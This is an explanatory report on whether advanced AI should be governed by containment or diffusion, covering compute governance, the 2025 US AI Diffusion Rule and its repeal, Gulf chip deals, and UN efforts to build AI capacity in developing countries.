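# Should AI be governed as a technology to contain or as one to diffuse?

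## Before 2025: AI compared with nuclear technology and with electricity

Governments disagree about whether to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in few hands or to help it spread. Containment means limiting who can obtain advanced chips, model weights or access to models. Diffusion means both the spread of a technology to new users and countries and the policy meant to speed that spread. People who favour containment usually cite nuclear technology as a precedent, because only nine states have nuclear weapons some eighty years after the first test. People who favour diffusion cite electricity, which enriched the countries that used it across their whole economies.

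The comparisons of AI with nuclear technology and with electricity took shape before January 2025, when the United States first tried to ration AI chips worldwide, and both are still in use. The nuclear comparison appeared in September 2026 in AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A day later, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) listed nuclear weapons among the global risks that governments have governed before.

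### What a government can restrict or spread

Developers make a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute (the processing power used to train and run models) can run the model. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A government therefore has four things it can act on.

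| | Can anyone count it? | Can anyone copy it? | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, by number and by performance | No, each new chip needs a specialised factory | Only by seizure or disconnection, though a state can stop new sales |
| Closed weights | Poorly, since training leaves many copies | Yes, if someone steals or leaks the files | The owner can delete them but cannot prove it |
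| Released weights | No | Yes, at almost no cost | No |
| Access to a hosted model | Yes, by account and by request | No, though its answers can help train another model | Yes, at any time |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Controls on large data centres can therefore stop someone from training a frontier model but do little to stop them from running a copy.

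### The nuclear bargain

The first plan for nuclear control, the Baruch Plan, failed. The United States presented it to the United Nations in 1946, and it would have given an international body ownership of the world's dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them discuss this failure at length. One explanation in that literature is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent.

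Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, opened for signature in 1968, non-nuclear states renounce the weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The arrangement is thus half nonproliferation, in the sense of stopping a dangerous technology from reaching more holders, and half a diffusion programme. The IAEA, founded in 1957 after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, has always had the job of promoting reactors and isotopes as well as policing them.

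The two halves of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have always been in tension. India, which stayed outside the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sensitive sales. Non-nuclear states complain that the nuclear states have not kept their disarmament promise. Anyone who cites the treaty as a model for AI therefore has to explain what states would receive in return for what they give up, and why they should believe they will get it.

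### Chips in the place of uranium

The most developed case for treating AI in a similar way came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, and its allies at universities and OpenAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the inputs to a model: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so a state has little hope of controlling them once someone publishes them, as the US government discovered in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute requires chips, which are physical objects, and four properties make them easier to govern.

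- **Detectable.** A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Buildings of that kind need permits and power lines, and most show up on satellite images, although an owner could hide one underground.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can refuse others its use, and a chip busy with one computation cannot do another at the same time.
- **Quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Nobody can measure a country's research talent so neatly.
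- **Made by a concentrated supply chain.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designs over 90% of data-centre graphics processors.

The concentration of chip suppliers may make AI easier to control than nuclear technology. Sastry and colleagues count between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees, but only one company at some steps of the chip supply chain.

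None of this settles who should have the chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter summary, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out that governments could also use their control over compute to direct it to academics, startups or low- and middle-income countries. They also warn that central control could strengthen those already in power and entrench authoritarian regimes, and they concede that readers may fairly suspect bias in a paper that several OpenAI employees helped write. Their preferred safeguard is to leave small-scale computing alone, but this would also exempt some specialised models that need very little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed.

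### An agency, a chip treaty and a pause

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for something like an IAEA for the most powerful AI. A UN advisory body considered an AI agency the following year but did not recommend one for the time being. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described how such an agency might persuade states to comply. Each state would first regulate its own largest training runs, requiring advance notice to the government, risk assessments and, in time, audits of data centres. An International AI Agency would then check those national regimes against common safeguards, and would also promote research and the sharing of benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to take part, since only those with a certified regime could import state-of-the-art chips. Belfield would begin with unique identifiers and a registry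 for chips, then add chain-of-custody records and random audits, and later build security features into the chips themselves.

This copies the nuclear exchange fairly closely, with chips in place of reactors, but leaves out the promise to disarm. The states that already lead in AI would accept inspection but keep their lead. Hatz records the objection that a "club" of advanced states would deepen global stratification, a complaint also made about the nuclear treaty. According to one interpretation in Hatz's review, the superpowers agreed to that treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both saw an interest in limiting further spread. No event comparable to Hiroshima has yet produced a shared view of what AI might do.

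Some safety advocates want to go further and stop the development of more capable models. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide ban on training above a set amount of compute, enforced through limits built into chips, a global registry and production quotas. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, more cautiously asks governments to keep the ability to stop development later. They would do this by tracking existing chips, keeping chip manufacture in few places and steering small buyers towards renting computing instead of buying chips.

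In Barnett's scenario, a state trains a model that can cause a catastrophe, or that can help build one that does, then regrets it and deletes the weights. Its rivals could not confirm the deletion, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. From then on, restraint would require watching every cluster able to run the model, which is much harder than watching the clusters able to train it. Nobody knows in advance which model will cross the line, so Barnett argues for acting early. The argument is strong if such a model is a real possibility, but the proposal demands more than the word "option" suggests. Barnett accepts that a halt lasting more than a few months would need restrictions on AI research itself, and that world leaders are unlikely to accept the necessary inspections today. The proposed precedent is the START treaties, in which Washington and Moscow allowed intrusive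 inspection of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The plainest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI is easier to copy. Sastry and colleagues observe that published information about bomb design has rarely been enough to produce a bomb, because the fissile material is so hard to make. Using a trained model requires no comparable material, so a person with moderate skill in machine learning who downloads the weights can skip the expensive step of training.

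Legitimate and harmful uses are harder to tell apart with AI than with nuclear technology. Inspectors can infer a good deal from the enrichment level of uranium, since power reactors mostly run on fuel below 5% and weapons use around 90%. The same capable AI model may serve both a hospital and a fraudster, and inspecting its weights would not distinguish the two uses. Restrictions on AI therefore fall far more heavily on legitimate users than restrictions on enrichment do. Chips also emit no radiation, so the port detectors used to find nuclear material cannot find them.

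Then there is the falling cost of any given capability. Physics fixes how much highly enriched uranium a simple bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability drops every year as researchers find better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale using scores from 38 benchmarks, and then assumed that

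capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the return to extra compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Within each of three families of Meta's Llama models the training recipe stays the same, so differences between the models reveal k, which averaged 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

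If a capability first appears in a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the United States began to apply extra scrutiny in 2023, then two years later, with the requirement falling sixfold each year, it needs about 2.8 × 10^24 operations. If one H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, a plausible figure, the original run needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The later run needs about 900 chips for the same period, so a rule written for the original cluster would not cover it.

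The sixfold figure is uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate for models from 2023 to 2025 at 16- to 60-fold a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues, the strongest advocates of a fixed ceiling, admit that such progress would soon make it obsolete and suggest that experts revise it regularly. Some in the industry have begun to discuss limits based on other measures. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories pace themselves by how well their models predict text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that this measure ignores the second stage of training, in which models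 learn to write code and solve science problems.

Defenders of compute governance had an answer to falling costs before most of these estimates appeared. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of better methods. Under the access effect, more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, everyone gets more from the same budget, including the company with the largest budget. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore keep appearing first at the companies with the most compute, and a regulator who watches those few companies would see them first.

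Later evidence lends this some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so leaders are adding chips as well as improving their methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that yield larger gains at larger scale, so small developers would gain less than the overall estimate suggests. But the reply concerns who is ahead, and if a capability is dangerous in itself, a leader's better model helps only if it can defend against the worse one. Pilz and colleagues think this is likely in cybersecurity, where a stronger model can find the flaws first, but doubtful in biotechnology. They claim only that oversight of the largest developers addresses the worst risks "at least for a time".

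### Electricity and the case for adoption

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity across many industries once they reorganise around it. That reorganisation took decades. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and only a little over half by the early 1920s. Early adopters had replaced a steam engine with a large motor driving the same shafts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out the factory to suit the work.

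Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, built a theory of national power on this pattern in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, and that this depends on a broad base of people with ordinary engineering skills. The usual account holds instead that a country rises by inventing and dominating the leading industries of its day. In the decades before 1914, Germany dominated synthetic dyes and led in much of chemistry, but the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools through American manufacturing, from firearms and sewing machines to bicycles and cars, and to the colleges that trained mechanical engineers in large numbers.

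Applied to AI, the theory suggests that governments should focus on how widely AI is adopted rather than on who owns the best model. But Ding studies only three industrial revolutions, and the theory is about economic leadership among great powers over several decades. It therefore can't be used to determine whether a poor country gains more from its own chips or from rented ones, and it has little bearing on a technology that might do great harm within a year of its invention. A government that accepts the theory could promote adoption at home and still deny chips to a rival to slow adoption there.

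The two comparisons may describe different parts of the same technology. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its rare and irreversible outcomes and to industrialisation in its ordinary ones. This is a reasonable description, but a government deciding whether to license a chip shipment still has to choose between the comparisons, because the same chips can contribute to both kinds of outcome.

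### Preparing for the spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is the wrong aim for AI, even for someone worried about misuse. They argue that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, and that as costs fall a government would have to police ever more people, any one of whom could defeat the policy with a single release. Concentrating AI in a few licensed companies would also create single points of failure and leave defenders with fewer tools. They prefer resilience, meaning a stronger ability for society to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. For instance, they would rely on email and browser filters to stop AI-written phishing, because these work whichever model wrote the message.

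This argument is persuasive for fraud and for much of cybersecurity, where defenders can patch, filter and restore. It is weakest for the case that worries Barnett most, an attack too severe to recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will bring such a break with the past. Much of their disagreement with the safety advocates is about that forecast, and the merits of chip controls are secondary.

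Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, took a position between them in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025). Toner accepts that some capabilities may prove dangerous and that they will spread, since holding them back indefinitely would require ever more intrusive control over ordinary computers. But a capability becomes widely available only some time after the first model has it. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to build defences, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Sastry and colleagues had come close to the same view a year earlier, when they wrote that compute controls may affect when capabilities become available, and to whom, more than whether they become available at all.

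The efficiency estimates give a rough idea of how long such a buffer might last. A developer with one thirty-sixth of the leader's compute and no growth in its budget trails by two years at the sixfold rate, a little over three years at threefold, and less than eleven months at MIRI's upper figure of sixtyfold. These figures assume that the leader keeps its weights closed. If the leader or a thief publishes them, the buffer ends that day, so Toner's plan still needs containment to work for a while.

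## January 2025 to early 2026: the US AI Diffusion Rule, its repeal and the export drive

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration claimed authority over nearly every large sale of advanced AI chips in the world. Export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods go to foreign buyers, had covered these chips since 2022, first for China and then for several dozen other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, extended them to every country in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule.

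Officials worried that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not reach. They also worried that, even without smuggling, a country with cheap power and public money could attract the clusters that train frontier models, which would make those models easier to steal and leave Washington with less say over their use. The White House argued in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the United States must not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

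As its title suggested, the rule was partly meant to spread AI. The Bureau accepted that AI's benefits, such as drug development, climate modelling and tutoring, would not fully reach people abroad unless foreign companies could get chips in large numbers. Like the nuclear treaty, the rule offered access to those who agreed to safeguards.

### What each country could buy

The rule sorted the world into three groups.

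| | Advanced chips | Closed weights trained with 10^26 operations or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner countries:** the United States and 18 others, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No licence, if the buyer certifies that it will not pass the chips on or rent frontier-scale computing to outsiders | No licence, if the recipient secures them |
| **Capped countries:** most of the world, such as India, Poland, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Officials normally grant a licence until the country reaches its cap | Officials normally refuse, but a company based in a partner country may store weights there if it secures them |
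| **Embargoed countries:** those under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, plus Macau | Officials normally refuse | Officials normally refuse |

The caps used total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Each capped country could hold 790 million TPP of licensed chips through the end of 2027:

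790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* gives the same number. Newer chips would have used up the cap faster. Nvidia's GB200, at 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, counts as 40,000 TPP, so the cap allowed fewer than 20,000 of them. A government could get up to double the cap if the US accepted its promises to protect the chips.

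The Bureau meant the cap to permit any model short of the frontier. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 50,000 H100s in one cluster would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 58 days. A capped country could therefore have trained a model large enough to fall under the rule's control on model weights, if it put all its licensed chips in one cluster.

Small orders did not need a licence. A buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, after certifying that it had not exceeded the limit. A cluster of that size would need more than four and a half years for the same 10^26 run. But the Bureau counted only licensed chips towards a country's cap, so thirty companies in one country, each ordering the maximum, could have imported 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than the three-year cap.

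### Approved data-centre operators

Companies that wanted more chips could apply for approval as data-centre operators. They had to meet security standards for ownership, staff, supply chains and computer systems. Approved operators' chips did not count against the host country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

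A "universal" operator had to be headquartered in a partner country. One authorisation let it build anywhere except in embargoed countries, but it could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside partner countries and no more than 7% in any single non-partner country. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. A "national" operator could come from a capped country and received a quota for each country in which it built. The quota rose from 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.06 billion TPP (320,000 H100s) in 2027. The Bureau set these figures to stay about twelve months behind the largest training clusters.

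An American cloud company that owned a million H100s, for example, could have installed 70,000 of them in India, more than the national cap would have allowed all of India's unapproved buyers combined. The rule also put no new limits on using American models over the internet. It therefore restricted owning computing power much more tightly than using it. This mattered a great deal to a government that wanted to train its own models, though little to a hospital in Nairobi that wanted a chatbot.

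### The 10^26 threshold for weights

The weights control was the first of its kind. It covered closed models from American developers and closed foreign models trained on chips that depend on US technology. The Bureau set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because copies of smaller models were already stored on servers around the world, and because its experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities much easier. A single theft would be very hard to reverse, so officials would normally refuse exports of such weights to companies from capped countries.

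Open-weight models were exempt. The Bureau judged that their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of none above the threshold. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since a thief could download the open one instead. This reasoning is logical, but the open-weight exemption meant that a developer could publish a very large model without a licence, yet would probably be refused a licence to export a closed one to a single customer in Delhi.

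Training compute turned out to be a poor guide to which models were the most capable. In December 2026 Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which put them below the threshold the Bureau had set less than two years earlier. The Bureau had said that it would consider better measures as they appeared, so the rule might have changed had it stayed in force. The exception for small orders would also have become outdated, because at the sixfold yearly rate, 1,700 H100s could after two years do what took 61,000 at the start.

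### The case for the rule

The rule's supporters mainly argued that the American lead in chips was temporary and that Washington should use it while it lasted. Lennart Heim, a co-author of the compute-governance papers who was then at the research institute RAND, saw the rule as a way to tie other countries' data centres to American security standards before those countries had an alternative. The scale of smuggling also strengthened the supporters' case. In June 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

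Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the administration to keep the rule and strengthen it. The company expected that the first nation to build "powerful AI", possibly by 2027, would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It cited a CNAS estimate that countries confined to older, export-compliant chips could by 2027 face training costs ten times those on current chips. Anthropic also warned that the United States could lose the data centre industry to China, as it had with solar panels and lithium-ion batteries. Both were invented in the United States, but Chinese firms now control over 90% of the solar industry and 80% of battery capacity.

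The industrial argument is weaker than the security argument. Solar manufacturing grew in China largely through low costs and state support, and limits on American exports would not have prevented it. The security argument depends on how much the caps would have reduced smuggling. Anthropic asked the government to lower the threshold below which orders needed no licence, because smugglers could keep their orders under it, and to spend more on enforcement. It also asked that capped countries with secure data centres be allowed to obtain more chips through agreements between governments.

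Anthropic had a commercial interest in the Diffusion Rule. It needs many chips and sells none, so a rule that kept chips in the United States would have eased its supply and slowed its Chinese competitors. Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic and supply its computing power, were also well placed to become universal operators.

### The objections

Nvidia, whose customers would have faced limits on the chips they could buy, called the rule a "regulatory morass" and complained that it would control technology already found in gaming PCs. The complaint about gaming was mostly wrong, because the rule extended an existing exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres to the whole world, except embargoed countries and companies based in them.

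Oracle's Ken Glueck predicted that the rule would shrink the market for American chipmakers by 80% and hand it to China. Oracle was then planning to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, where the 7% limit could have constrained it. An 80% fall in sales is hard to believe, because the largest buyers were the partner countries, which could still buy almost freely. China also didn't have much to sell. According to Anthropic, Huawei's newest chip delivered half the performance per watt of Nvidia's GB200, and only about a fifth of the chips produced of an earlier model were free of defects.

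John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution, made a version of the argument that is harder to rebut. He argued that capped countries would look for other suppliers, and their orders would help build up the industry Washington wanted to hold back. A government planning data centres for the next fifteen years cares about who will still sell to it in 2035 as well as who has the best chip today. The rule set no caps for the years after 2027, which would not have reassured such a government. Supporters could reply that countries could get far more chips through approved operators and government assurances, but this depended on an American security review that Washington could change.

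The European Commission objected on the day the rule was published. Only ten of the 27 EU members were partner countries, so a German company that received chips freely would have needed American permission to pass them on to a Polish company, even though both are in the single market. The Commission said that the EU was not a security risk and that selling to all its members was in America's interest. The cap of 50,000 H100s per country might not have constrained most of the excluded members immediately, but a few weeks later the Commission announced plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. A single gigafactory would have put an excluded member over its cap unless the operator won approval.

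India's electronics industry association expected little effect at first but warned that the rule could delay or shrink data centres needing several hundred thousand chips, which would benefit foreign companies. The immediate harm would have been small because India's public compute programme was then buying far fewer chips than the cap allowed. The association was right about foreign companies, as the 70,000-chip example suggests. The cap was also crude because it gave India, with 1.4 billion people, the same allowance as Malta, with about half a million.

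### Repeal and the export programme

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, days before its main requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, partly because the rule treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it.

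The Trump administration preferred to promote exports. Executive Order 14320, signed in July 2025, created a programme to sell complete American AI systems abroad, with chips, models and applications in one package. According to the International Trade Administration's *AI Exports Program RFI* (2025), a group of companies had to name its target countries, explain who would build, own and operate the data centres, and say what federal help it wanted. It also had to comply with export controls, so the programme eased the licensing process but did not abolish it.

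The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups in the export scheme in November 2026. By then the administration had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in official documents and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu". When a buyer chooses a package, the package gets a faster export-control review and its sellers get priority for federal finance. From 30 November companies could also apply for help with single deals, without offering every layer.

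In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft rather than merely approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. This is a fair test for a diffusion policy, because if federal finance mostly supports sales to rich customers, it adds little to what the market would have spread on its own.

### The Gulf deals

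The largest agreements were made outside this programme. On 15 May 2025, the day companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a one-gigawatt first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus, led by the Emirati company G42 with American partners. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

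The purchases actually approved were smaller. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Each chip has a TPP of at least 40,000, so each company's allowance came to at least 1.4 billion TPP, almost twice what the old rule would have allowed a whole country under ordinary licences.

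Qatar followed on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets a ceiling of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, and 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. As in the earlier Gulf deals, rules cover physical access, remote access and customer identity checks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

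These terms are closer to the Diffusion Rule than its repeal suggests. If QAI's chips match the GB200, they amount to 4 billion TPP, which is five times the old national cap but less than the 5.06 billion that an approved national operator could have held in 2027 under the rule. The American companies' chips might have entered under universal authorisations. The main change is how a country qualifies. The Biden administration published a formula and a security standard, while the Trump administration negotiates with one government at a time. Qatar's deal follows a promise of an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States, and few other capped countries could offer anything similar.

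OpenAI runs a comparable scheme called OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025. It offers governments a local data centre and a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and public services, and asks them to invest in OpenAI's American data centres. The company presented it as a way to spread "democratic AI", although the first project, Stargate UAE, is in a federation of monarchies. By November 2026, regional funds were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion for the company, according to Lee (2026), *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, which also reported new agreements on energy and public services.

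### Deliveries and leverage

Much less had arrived by late 2026 than the announcements implied. Stargate UAE is to fill the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus. In late October its first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus, were still only expected that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. War also disrupted the design, and after Iran named the site as a target, the UAE began replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, as Stan (2026) reported in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. Elsewhere, Abu Dhabi's Aleria had deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI*. In Saudi Arabia, Humain was planning more than six gigawatts and seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات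 الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

The policy spreads AI, but the United States keeps much of its leverage as the supplier. It cannot easily take back chips already in Doha, but it can refuse the next shipment. American companies will also run two-thirds of the Qatari total. A customer that buys chips, models and security software from one country has more to lose in a dispute than one that buys only the chips. This may still be a good deal for many governments, because they get working AI years before they could build it themselves.

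G42 hopes to gain some independence by selling AI services to other countries from Abu Dhabi, which would make the UAE a supplier itself. That business would still depend on American permission, which can change quickly. The document that formally ended the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 also imposed new licence requirements on chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American companies operating there if they met reporting conditions.

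## 2024 to July 2026: the development agenda at the UN, the AI summits and in the Global South

Under both the Diffusion Rule and the deals that replaced it, Washington decided how many American chips other countries could have. Many governments in the Global South worry less about a dangerous model than about having little use of AI and no say in it. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned that most developing countries lack the means to build, govern or benefit from AI, and may end up dependent on foreign systems trained partly on their own data.

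Exclusion and dependence are different problems. A cheap subscription to a foreign chatbot reduces the first and adds to the second.

### What the figures show about access

Computing power is concentrated in the United States and China. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The research group Epoch AI had published the same shares in 2025, using company announcements and other public records. Epoch estimated that its data covered only 10–20% of world capacity, so the exact split is uncertain, but fuller data would be unlikely to show a low-income country with a significant share.

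Adoption is uneven too. World Bank economists estimated in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2025) that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT by mid-2025, against 0.7% in low-income countries. They based this on website traffic, which misses people who use AI through phone apps or messaging services. They also found that richer countries adopted the technology faster. This makes it hard to tell whether AI use raises incomes, because higher incomes raise AI use.

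Other widely quoted figures are even weaker evidence about economic growth, because they measure expected sales or expected use. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) forecast that the AI market would grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. In a 21-country survey by the UN Development Programme (UNDP) for its 2025 *Human Development Report*, about two-thirds of respondents in the less developed countries expected to use AI for education, health or work within a year.

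*The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Cerutti and colleagues, estimates the gains from AI using a model of the world economy. The model accounts for how much of each country's work AI could affect, how prepared the country is, and what access it has to data and technology. It shows that growth from AI in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Better access and preparation narrow the gap but are unlikely to close it, because poor countries have fewer of the office jobs where AI is assumed to help most. The result depends on the assumed link between access and productivity, so it isn't evidence for that link.

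Randomised trials give better evidence of causation, but on a much smaller scale. In a World Bank trial in Edo State, Nigeria, secondary-school students spent six weeks in after-school sessions using a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than students who did not attend, although some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser over WhatsApp and found no average effect on performance. Owners who had been doing well improved, while those who had been struggling did worse. Both trials used rented access to an American model. They suggest access can help when someone organises its use, but they don't show that access raises a country's growth or that a country needs its own data centre to benefit.

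### The UN advisory body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the first AI summit. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The count is somewhat unfair, since the sample included a statement by G7 ministers that non-members could not have joined. It measures who takes part when rich countries draft principles, not who has access to AI.

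The advisory body proposed a network of training centres that would share expertise, computing power and data, and a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". It also proposed a scientific panel and a regular intergovernmental dialogue. It did not recommend an AI agency. The members thought the comparison with the IAEA was limited, because nuclear energy involves specific materials and processes, largely under state control, while AI is a loose family of techniques developed mostly by companies. They preferred a small office in the UN Secretariat that would connect existing efforts, but said governments might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

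The General Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024 without a vote. The American resolution, in March, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for development. The Chinese resolution, in July, called for international help with capacity-building (the UN term for giving countries the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI). Neither resolution provided a budget. In the Global Digital Compact that September, governments agreed to set up the panel and the dialogue, and the Assembly established both by consensus in August 2025. On the fund, governments asked Guterres only for a list of voluntary financing options.

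### A fund still waiting for money

In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres sorted countries into five tiers, from tier 0, with unreliable power and almost no AI expertise, to tier 4, where companies develop their own large models. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Each would get a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and reusable models, and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

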